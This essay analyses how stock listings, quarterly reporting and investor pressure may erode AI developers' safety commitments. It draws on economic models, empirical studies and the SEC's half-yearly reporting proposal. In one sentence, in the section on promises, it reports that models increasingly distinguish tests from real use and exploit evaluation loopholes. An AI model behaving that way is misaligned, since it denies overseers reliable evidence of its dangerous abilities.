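# How quarterly reporting and competition affect AI developers' safety commitments

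## Who owns the leading AI developers and what they have promised

Companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises, called safety commitments, to test models before release, publish what they know of the risks, put resources into safety research and hold back any model that looks too dangerous. These commitments are easy to keep until a launch is due, when a quarter's revenue may depend on the new model while the safety team asks for six more weeks of tests.

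In a hypothetical case, investors expect revenue of $20 billion for the quarter ending on 31 December, including $1 billion from the new model, which is due on sale in mid-November. If the launch slips to January, the company reports $19 billion, 5% less than investors expected, and the shortfall becomes public within weeks. The missing $1 billion is only a little over 1% of a year's revenue at the same rate. The benefit of the tests is much harder to see. They may find nothing. They may also prevent an accident that nobody will ever hear about, or one that would have, years later, harmed people who own no shares in the company.

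In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, described the same choice, in which a company must decide whether it is satisfied that a very advanced model is safe or should "hold off for a couple of months to do extra tests". Investors' expectations are only one of the pressures on that decision. Rivals launch models, backers set conditions for their money, and product teams try to increase user numbers. The question is which of these pressures change what a company does about safety, how they reach the person who decides, and what counteracts them.

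### Ownership in December 2026

Two of the leading US-owned AI laboratories belong to publicly traded companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind, and Meta runs its own AI laboratories. Google listed on the stock market in 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, only in Alphabet, which also has a very large advertising business.

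Two more developers reached the stock market in 2026 through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which listed in June. SpaceX raised $85 billion, and its shares first jumped, to a valuation of $1.8 trillion, and then quickly tumbled (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of stock, NPR reported, and joined the few listed companies worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic is more relevant here because it sells little besides AI, so a poor quarter for Claude affects nearly all of its business, while Grok is only one part of SpaceX's accounts.

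OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, though it has begun the process of going public. A company that wants to list in the United States can first send a confidential draft of its registration statement, Form S-1, to the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sending a draft doesn't commit the company to listing. Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on 1 June and described it as an option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. OpenAI announced a confidential draft a week later. In a statement reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company said a listing might be a while off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company".

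In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 IPO on safety grounds, telling Fortune that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. He may well have been sincere, but safety can hardly be the whole explanation because, as Ma also notes, the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, with SpaceX's bumpy start on the market as a top consideration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

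The same account shows that private companies still depend on investors, even when they publish no quarterly accounts. OpenAI, which publishes none, was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

### Who can dismiss whom

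In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires and dismisses nearly everyone else, including the head of safety. So when a safety team asks for six more weeks, the request goes to people who all owe their jobs, directly or indirectly, to the stockholders.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. This duty does not require a board to maximize profit every quarter. US courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, and a board that postpones a launch because a dangerous product would cost the company more later is well within its duty. A delay is harder to defend if the board openly expects it to cost stockholders money even in the long run and chooses it for the sake of people outside the company.

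A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors would discount the stock because of this purpose.

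It is less clear how much the legal form does for safety. The experts Ortutay consulted thought Anthropic had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Anthropic had already acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to weigh it. The form gives legal cover to a board that wants to delay a launch, but does little to stop one that would rather go ahead.

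Several of these companies have also limited stockholders' power to elect the board. Many technology companies sell the public shares with few votes while the founders keep shares with many, an arrangement known as dual-class stock. This gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together a majority at Alphabet. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them, and a special share lets the co-founders decide who fills the other three seats. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business.

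This closes the most obvious route for impatient investors, because the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot vote out a board that delays a model. They can still sell. Tallarita predicted to NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to pressure the company. The price also matters to people inside the company. Each of the seven co-founders held stock worth more than $20 billion at the listing, and NPR put the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. The people who would decide on a delay, and many of those who would run the extra tests, therefore own stock that a delay might push down. This doesn't show that their holdings would sway them, and Tallarita, a lawyer, made the prediction in the week of the listing, before there was any conduct to observe.

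### Quarterly reports, guidance and forecasts

A listed US company files a quarterly report with unaudited accounts on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year, and an audited annual report after the fourth. Many companies also voluntarily publish earnings guidance, which is their own forecast of future results. The consensus forecast is the average of forecasts by analysts at banks and research firms.

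The share price already reflects what people expect, so on the day of the report it moves mostly on the gap between the result and the consensus forecast. Good results can therefore disappoint. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The company had not yet listed and had no official consensus forecast to miss, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, called this "not good growth" and estimated from prediction markets that the news had taken about 4% off the company's value. He thought the fall would have been larger if people had not already known that Anthropic's models were temporarily weak against OpenAI's.

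The SEC has proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. This was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Schrand, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms. In July, Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the CFA Institute and two other investor groups had warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients.

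Anthropic has been publicly traded for just over two weeks, so any statement about how quarterly reporting affects its safety decisions is a forecast and has to rely on evidence from other companies.

### The promises

Developers set out many of their commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that says which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Other promises come in blog posts, in pledges to governments, or in a chief executive's remarks. They are of five main kinds:

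- Testing before release. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test new models before launch. Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it committed itself to giving independent evaluators permanent access inside the company, at the level of an employee, as Ma reported.
- Published risk reports. Under the same 2023 pledge, each significant new model was to come with a public report on its safety tests, its abilities and its limits.
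- Safeguards tied to capability levels. The developer decides in advance that a model able to do a certain dangerous thing will need certain protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for reasons of this sort.
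- Resources for safety research. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.
- Conditions for pausing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, xAI among them, undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits set beforehand. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

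Some of these promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a risk report is on the company's website on launch day, though the report may be thin. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure what share of its computing power goes to safety research. Amodei's promise contains no date or test, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. It is also somewhat unclear how much Anthropic has promised to do regardless of its rivals. In September Amodei had called for a slower pace across the industry, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in the outside evaluators by itself but will do the rest only if its rivals do too.

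The value of a promise to test also depends on what the tests can find. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This gives safety teams better grounds for asking for more time, but also makes it harder for them to say how much time would be enough.

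Most of these practices are still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. Neither law sets a minimum budget for safety research or specifies a capability at which a developer must stop. On both points the public has to rely on the companies' promises, and a promise to stop is the one most likely to conflict with quarterly revenue.

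## Why frequent financial reports can shorten managers' horizons

Short-termism means giving up larger long-run value for better near-term results. Investors know that a company can improve one quarter's profit by putting off useful work. If they allow for this when they value the shares, the manager gains nothing, which weakens managers' common complaint that the stock market causes short-termism. In the 1980s many academic economists concluded that a manager who cared about the share price had no reason to be short-sighted. One of them, Michael Jensen, thought short-termism arose when managers owned too little stock or misunderstood how investors value companies.

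In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) showed with a model that a manager can cut good investments even when investors are rational and the manager doesn't fool them.

### Stein's model

A company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over time, and a temporary part due to luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately. Investors see only the total that the company reports, and they value its shares by using that total to forecast all later earnings.

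The manager can add to this period's earnings by "borrowing" from the next, for example by skipping an investment that would have earned more than the normal rate of return. The manager cuts the least valuable projects first, so the first dollar borrowed does almost no harm and each further dollar does more. The argument depends on investors being unable to see how much the manager has borrowed. Stein concedes that they can see a new factory, so he has in mind spending that looks like ordinary running costs, such as extra staff to look after clients.

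The manager cares about both long-run earnings and today's share price. Stein models this by assuming that the manager sells a fraction π of their own stock each period and keeps the rest, but notes that a takeover threat, a need to issue new stock, or pay tied to the share price could create the same concern.

The share price reacts more to reported earnings when they tell investors more about future earnings. Suppose an extra dollar of earnings reported today raises investors' forecast of earnings in every later year by *a* dollars. At a discount rate of *r*, that adds *a*/*r* dollars to the company's market value. If *a* is 0.4 and *r* is 10%, each extra dollar of reported earnings adds $4.

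The manager goes on borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r),

where c′(b) is what the last dollar borrowed will cost next period. A manager who sells no stock stops at 1 + r, which is the efficient point. One who sells a fifth of it, with the values above, keeps going until the last extra dollar reported today costs about $2.48 next year.

Investors expect this borrowing and subtract it from the reported figure. The manager still borrows, because investors will subtract the same amount either way, and an honest report would look like a bad period. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if the manager stopped borrowing and investors stopped subtracting, but once investors trusted the figures, the manager could raise the share price by borrowing again.

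### A worked example with postponed safety work

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could apply to an AI developer. Suppose a manager can postpone *b* million dollars of safety work. This raises reported profit by *b* and lowers the company's long-run value by b²/200, also in millions. The manager puts a weight of 0.2 on today's market value and 0.8 on long-run value, and each reported dollar moves market value by 4. The manager therefore chooses *b* to make this as large as possible:

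0.2 × 4b − 0.8 × b²/200

Postponing another $1 million of work adds 0.8 through the first term and subtracts 0.8 × b/100 through the second. These amounts are equal at b = 100, so the manager postpones $100 million of work, and the company loses 100²/200, or $50 million.

Investors foresee this and subtract $100 million from the reported profit before they make their forecasts. Postponing the work therefore doesn't raise the share price, and if anything lowers it slightly, because investors also expect the $50 million loss. If one manager refuses to postpone and does all the work on time, investors still subtract $100 million, so the company looks $100 million less profitable than it is and its market value falls by $400 million. The manager counts this as a loss of 0.2 × 400 = 80 and a gain of only 0.8 × 50 = 40, and so ends up worse off even though the company is more valuable.

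A manager who gives today's price a weight of *w* postpones $400w/(1 − w) million. Halving the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the amount postponed, *b*, from $100 million to about $44 million. The company's loss falls proportionally more, from $50 million to about $10 million, because it grows with the square of *b*. At a weight of 0.4, the manager would postpone about $267 million and the company would lose about $356 million.

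In Stein's model, the large holdings of Anthropic's founders and staff, which might have reassured Jensen, encourage patience if their owners mean to keep them for many years but add to the pressure if they want to sell soon. Cash also helps, since a company that doesn't need to issue stock can worry less about today's price. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it is hard to say how long that protection would last.

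Investors' expectations also matter, because refusing to postpone spending hurts a manager only when investors expect the manager to postpone it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If investors believed the prospectus, a costly delay later would surprise them more.

Young companies may feel less of this pressure, according to the model. When future profit depends on a product that does not exist yet, investors learn little from current earnings, so the stock price hardly reacts to them. Stein repeats a money manager's joke about analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic's earnings have arguably turned positive, since it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Stein adds that combining a research company with a mature business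 can increase the pressure, because managers may cut the research budget to improve the mature business's earnings. But the mature business may also supply cash, so that the researchers don't have to please new investors.

Investors sometimes focus on growth rather than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied companies that must choose between growth and profit margins while investors shift their emphasis between the two. If investors judge an AI developer mainly by its growth, its managers face more pressure to launch on time than to cut the safety budget, because a delayed model brings in no revenue. A manager could then meet the launch date by shortening tests that investors never see.

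### Reporting more often

Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2014) studied how often companies report, which Stein's model leaves out, in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short‐Termism*. They had worked out their model in a 2012 draft with a slightly stronger title, *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*.

The company's manager decides whether to invest and, if so, in which of two projects that cost the same. The long-term project is worth more overall, whether business conditions are good or bad, but the short-term project tends to bring in more cash in the first period. Neither is worth its cost if conditions are bad. The manager has private evidence about the conditions. Investors can see that the company has invested, but they don't know the manager's evidence or which project the manager chose. Some stockholders will sell after the first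 period and the others after the second, and the manager acts in the interests of both groups.

Short-termism arises here when investors have to guess a project's worth from the cash reported so far. Impatient stockholders alone are not enough to cause it. If investors knew everything the manager knew, even the stockholders who sold early would want the long-term project, because the price they got would already include the value of its later cash. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes the same point about traders with very short holding periods.

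How the manager behaves then depends on the reports:

- With no reports at all, investors cannot tell good investments from bad ones. They value every investment as an average one, and because the model assumes that the average investment loses money, the manager makes none.
- With a single report after the second period, the manager never picks the short-term project, however impatient the stockholders are, because early cash cannot move a price set before anyone has seen it. The manager does make some investments that are likely to lose money, since investors cannot distinguish them from better ones.
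- With a report after each period, strong early cash makes investors more confident about conditions and raises the first price. If enough stockholders plan to sell at that price, the manager switches to the short-term project. If few do, the manager stays with the long-term one, and the extra report does nothing but good, because it deters more of the losing investments.

Under this model, the merits of the SEC's proposal to allow half-yearly reports therefore depend on how impatient the stockholders are and how many bad projects the extra quarterly reports would prevent. Those reports may not deter bad projects, since *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, found that frequent reports made participants modestly more short-sighted without reducing overinvestment.

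Half-yearly reports would reduce the effect of a delay on an AI developer but not remove it. The $1 billion shortfall from the hypothetical launch delay would be 2.5% of a $40 billion half-year, instead of 5% of a quarter. Investors would also usually wait longer to see it in the accounts.

Gigler and colleagues expect that an apparently easier cure, a pay contract that rewards managers only for long-run cash, would fail because current stockholders would want to undo it. Once the contract had convinced future buyers that the manager would be patient, current stockholders would profit if the manager boosted the early figures after all. This reasoning suggests that a safeguard is weak if current stockholders can cancel it.

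### Why safety work fits the models

Much safety work reduces profit immediately. According to the accounting firm EisnerAmper, US accounting rules require a company to record the cost of monitoring and maintaining an AI model as an expense when the cost is incurred, unless the work adds new functions. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) gives the same rule for data that a company generates solely for one research project. Some other costs can be spread over several years. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* includes the pay of staff who work directly on certain software for the company's own use. A developer that cancels $100 million of safety work may raise this quarter's profit by the full amount, but canceling $100 million of servers that it would have written off evenly over five years raises profit by only about $5 million a quarter.

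Other AI research is accounted for in much the same way, so this alone doesn't explain why managers would single out safety. A more important difference is that research on abilities produces a better model that customers can try, while safety work succeeds when nothing goes wrong. A quarter without an accident looks the same whether the company tested carefully or was lucky. The manager in the worked example knew that the loss would be b²/200. Real managers have to estimate it, and one who wants to launch can always believe that the true figure is lower.

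Outsiders are even less able to judge. Gigler and colleagues describe managers' information in general as "soft, sensitive and unverifiable", which is largely true of safety tests. A company might report how many tests it ran, but readers would still not know whether the tests were hard enough. Publishing the tests in full could help people misuse the model.

Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the company. In the worked example, suppose half of the long-run loss falls on outsiders, so the company's own loss is only b²/400. The same manager would then postpone $200 million of work, and the total loss would rise from $50 million to $200 million. Patient investors don't solve this problem, because even a company that plans decades ahead may ignore losses it will never bear. In a related argument about research in general, Terry (2022) says that short-term pressure can restrain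 managers who would otherwise spend more than is best for their company, and still leave society worse off, because others share in the benefits of research.

### Where the fit is poor

Investors have been very willing to pay for distant returns from AI, so the stock market does not punish everything that lowers current profit. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company put $7.72 billion of capital spending into AI that quarter. Investors still bought $85 billion of its shares in June.

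In *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?* (1993), the economists Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole modeled managers who care about the near-term share price. In their model, managers invest too little when investors cannot observe the investment, and too much when investors can see the investment but not how productive it is. Careful testing resembles the first case. Data centers resemble the second, because investors can see the spending, so the same company could overspend on computers while underfunding its safety team. By the same logic, a developer might produce too many safety documents, which are visible, and do too little of the work behind them.

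A company's share price can rise after it announces a big investment even if its managers are short-sighted. Stein points out that such managers approve only unusually profitable projects, which investors have more reason to welcome.

A visible accident is a more serious difficulty, because postponing work can then lower the company's value before the manager has sold any stock. Suppose each $1 million of postponed work adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that cuts the company's market value by $20 billion before the next report. The expected loss of $2 million halves the gain from each reported dollar, so the manager postpones $50 million of work instead of $100 million.

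Anthropic has warned investors at length that such accidents are possible. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section of its prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The section includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But investors can't tell from a general warning whether the company skipped two weeks of tests on its latest model. Fear of an accident will restrain managers most when the harm would be quick, public and easy to trace, and much less when it would surface years after they had sold their shares.

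## What studies of listed companies show about reporting and safety

Many finance chiefs admit to the behavior that the models predict. In a survey of 401 senior financial executives in the United States, published by John Graham and colleagues in 2005, 78% said they would give up some of their company's value to meet an earnings target or smooth reported profits. Some admitted to cutting capital spending or putting off equipment maintenance. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) quotes Paul Polman, who ended Unilever's quarterly reports in 2009. He said that quarterly commitments no longer led its managers to discuss whether to "postpone the launch of a brand by a month or two."

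Polman was defending his own decision, and a survey can't show how much useful work companies lose or whether they would lose less if they reported less often. To find out, researchers compare companies that had to change how often they reported with similar companies that did not.

### What happened to investment

Changes to US reporting rules between 1950 and 1970 came close to an experiment on the effects of more frequent reporting. The SEC required only annual accounts until 1955, then half-yearly ones, and quarterly ones from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed its companies to report quarterly since the 1920s, but the smaller American Stock Exchange didn't start doing so until 1962. So each time the SEC changed its rules, some companies had to start reporting more often while others already reported quarterly.

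Kraft and colleagues found 545 cases of a company that had to switch to quarterly reporting, and matched each with a company of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly. They compared changes in the two groups' investment over the five years before and after the switch. The companies that switched cut their capital spending by 1.9% of total assets relative to the others. This is a large drop, since the average company in the wider sample spent 8.6% of its assets a year. On a second measure, growth in net fixed assets, the drop was 1.5% of assets. Spending stayed lower for at least five years.

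Kraft and colleagues found that productivity and sales growth both fell after the companies cut investment. If the companies had cut only wasteful spending, which Gigler and colleagues' model allows for, they should have become more productive. The cuts were concentrated in industries where investments take a long time to pay off, and inventories and other short-term assets did not fall in a similar way. This is fairly good evidence that the companies gave up worthwhile projects.

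The study is weaker evidence about research or safety. Figures on research spending were missing for more than 80% of the sample, so the study covers factories and machines. Half the companies in the wider sample had assets of $25 million or less, in the dollars of the time. The 545 cases also include companies that moved from annual to half-yearly reports, so 1.9% is not an estimate of what a company would gain today by moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Other researchers who studied the same period found that more frequent reports also had a benefit, because they lowered companies' cost of raising money by more than 0.6 percentage points.

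Britain provides a more recent test, with a different result. From 2007 listed companies there had to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports, and in November 2014 the regulator dropped the requirement. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that had to start publishing these statements with companies that had already chosen to report quarterly. Its main sample has 4,079 observations from 2005 to 2010, each covering one company in one year. The study measured capital spending, fixed assets, research and intangible assets, and found that neither the start of the requirement nor its end had much effect on investment. The financial crisis began soon after the requirement did, but the result was the same when the researchers replaced 2008–2010 with 2011–2013.

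However, the British statements were short and gave few financial figures. They averaged five pages, and of the 100 that the researchers read closely, only 10 contained both an income statement and a balance sheet. Among the companies that had to start reporting, 4% gave quarterly figures for both sales and earnings. In Stein's model the pressure comes from reported earnings, so a few pages of description with no profit figure should do little harm. Kraft and colleagues make the same point about an earlier version of the British study. The study is therefore weak evidence about the American Form 10-Q, but better evidence that a regulator can ask for brief quarterly updates without depressing investment.

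A study in Singapore had a similar result, which thin reports can't explain because the quarterly reports there contained accounts. Companies had to report quarterly only if their market value was above S$75 million, so Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) could compare companies just above and just below that value. According to the SEC, they found that the requirement reduced the value of smaller companies but did not make their investment more short-sighted. Companies of that size may have few impatient stockholders, in which case Gigler and colleagues would expect no effect on investment.

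Some evidence that quarterly reporting distorts companies' decisions is weaker than it looks. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues found that European companies manipulated their real activities more, for example by cutting discretionary spending, once they had to issue quarterly statements. Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for Britain with reporting data they had collected by hand, and the effect disappeared. They also noticed that the commercial databases fill in missing quarters by halving the half-year figure. If a company reports £10 million for a half-year, the database records £5 million for each quarter, whether or not the company published quarterly figures.

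The case that frequent reports cause large cuts in investment thus depends mostly on one careful study of how small companies behaved more than fifty years ago. In the laboratory experiment described earlier, where the researchers set the reporting frequency themselves, the effect was modest. A modest effect seems the best guess for today too, though markets have changed so much since 1970 that the true effect could be larger or smaller.

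### Injuries and pollution

Research on earnings targets deals more directly with safety. Companies fear missing the consensus forecast because even a tiny shortfall can make their share price drop sharply. eBay's fell 22% when the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* summarizes Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's research on whether efforts to avoid such a shortfall make workers less safe.

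"Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety" (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combines companies' earnings results with injury records from the US workplace safety regulator for 2002 to 2011. The data cover 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years, each of which is one workplace in one year. Companies that exactly met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, which are the most likely to have strained to do so, had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. At a workplace that would otherwise have 50 injuries a year, that is six more. Estimates range from 5% to 15%, depending on the comparison.

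Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. Among companies that met or just beat their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Injuries were also higher where each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Managers can cut spending and push for more output without intending to make the workplace more dangerous.

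This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned companies to face a tight target. If the cause were busy years bringing both more accidents and better profits, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should also have had many injuries, and they are in the comparison group. Employers report their own injuries, and a company willing to manipulate its profit figures might also leave out some injuries, in which case the real difference is larger than 12%. The data are yearly, so they can't show whether a quarterly target is worse than an annual one.

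The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers in states with expensive compensation presumably faced much the same pressure to meet the forecast as managers elsewhere, but they had more reason to resist it.

Daniel Bradley, Connie Mao and Chi Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to point the other way. Analysts' forecasts create the target that managers try to meet, but analysts also ask questions, and a manager whom many people are watching may find it harder to neglect safety at a plant. It probably matters that injuries leave a public record. Attention from analysts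 may harm research, because its quality is harder to observe. The SEC cites a study by Jie He and Xuan Tian in which companies followed by more analysts produced fewer and less influential patents.

A company has to replace injured workers and often compensate them, but the harm from pollution falls mostly on people outside the company, as would much of the harm from an unsafe AI model. In *Gone with the Wind* (2021), Zheng Liu and colleagues found that plants released more toxic emissions when the parent company met or just beat its forecast, the same pattern Caskey and Ozel found in injuries. This makes it less likely that the injury result is a quirk of one dataset.

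### The case that short-termism is overstated

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks that complaints about the stock market's short-termism are exaggerated. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he looks at the economy as a whole rather than at individual companies. Research spending has risen as a share of the US economy, when it should have fallen if investors had become more short-sighted. Investors have given their highest valuations to technology companies that spend heavily on long-term projects, including some that lost money for years. Where business investment did weaken, it also weakened in countries whose companies depend less on the stock market. Investors' willingness to invest in loss-making AI businesses also fits Roe's argument.

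But a rising total does not show what the total would otherwise have been. Researchers who compare similar companies sometimes find differences in investment. Kraft and colleagues cite work by John Asker and colleagues (2015), who found that private companies invest more each year than public ones, by between 3.7% and 6.8% of assets. If that is right, being listed at all matters more than how often a listed company reports. National figures can also hide pressure that companies feel only at certain times, such as when they are about to fall just short of their forecasts. And research spending is a poor guide to training, inspection or maintenance, which investors rarely see and take little interest in.

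Roe also thinks people blame short-termism for harms, such as damage to the climate, that companies cause because the harms fall on other people. The pollution study is consistent with both explanations, since companies near their forecasts polluted more, but the others polluted too. If Roe is right, reporting less often would do little to reduce harm to outsiders.

### The proposal to report twice a year

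On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly, with a single new Form 10-S replacing their three Form 10-Qs. President Trump had called for the change the previous September, to encourage companies to plan for the long term. Cohen, Downes and colleagues explain how it would work in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*. A company would opt in by ticking a box on its annual report and could not change this choice until the next one. Form 10-S would contain the same kinds of information as Form 10-Q, and an auditor would still review the accounts. Companies that left the box blank would continue to report quarterly.

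Supporters of letting companies report half-yearly argue that the quarterly cycle distorts decisions and attracts short-term investors. FCLTGlobal, an organization that promotes long-term investing, made this case to the SEC. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, hopes the option will also persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The SEC calls the academic literature "mixed" on whether quarterly reporting is a main cause of short-termism, citing both the British and the Singapore results. It estimates that a company that switched would save $198,000 a year in direct costs, because three quarterly reports cost $330,000 and one half-yearly report would cost $132,000. That saving would be small for Anthropic, which took in about as much every minute and a half in the third quarter.

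The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) sets out the main objections from large investors. The council represents pension funds, endowments and similar investors with about $5.2 trillion under management. It argues that investors would have less information, would struggle to compare companies that report at different intervals, and would learn about errors or fraud later. It also argues that less frequent reporting would worsen short-termism, because investors would spend more effort guessing how a company was doing, prices would swing more, and everyone would watch the share price more closely. This is plausible, since each report would have to resolve six months of uncertainty instead of three. But it is a prediction, and the council's members have an obvious interest in getting information often.

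Other critics accept the SEC's aim but think it has chosen the wrong method. *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (Minow, 2026) endorses the view of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, that the SEC should discourage companies from issuing quarterly earnings guidance. Unlike a report of past results, guidance is a promise that managers then feel they must keep. In a survey by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, 85% of respondents said that managers' incentives and pay matter significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting.

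Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, has been using AI to help sort the public letters about the plan. By his count, more than 170,000 original letters had arrived as of 8 August and 99.5% of them opposed it, according to *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* (Roland, 2026). There were also about 52,000 petition signatures and form letters, according to *Almost nobody wants this SEC change* (Axios, 2026). People who are content with a proposal seldom write in, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly people feel than of how opinion divides. Still, about 70% of CFA Institute members also opposed letting companies choose.

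The SEC may adopt the plan despite the opposition. In July, *Investors are flooding the SEC with complaints* (Tolomia, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was likely to go ahead in some form. If it does, the first companies could switch as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute.

### Whether fewer reports would reduce the pressure

The share price usually moves before the quarterly report is published. Most large companies first publish an earnings release, a short voluntary announcement of the results, and often hold a conference call with analysts afterwards. Larger companies issue a release with more than 90% of their quarterly filings. The SEC reviewed the research and concluded that markets react strongly to the release and much less to a Form 10-Q that repeats the same figures a week later. The proposal would therefore make the 10-Q optional without changing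 the earnings release, which is already voluntary and draws the stronger reaction from investors.

A company that switched to Form 10-S could still announce its sales and profit every quarter. The SEC calls such companies "hybrid reporters". Cohen and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, expect many companies to do this, at least at first, and think small companies are more likely than large ones to stop announcing quarterly results. Nearly two years after Britain ended a similar requirement, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped publishing the extra reports, and those that did were more likely to lose analysts.

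A single company will find it difficult to keep withholding a figure that most others publish, because investors may suspect it has something to hide. Lenders often require quarterly accounts anyway, and a company that expects to sell shares or bonds needs recent figures to show buyers. AI developers raise money often, so withholding figures seems difficult for them.

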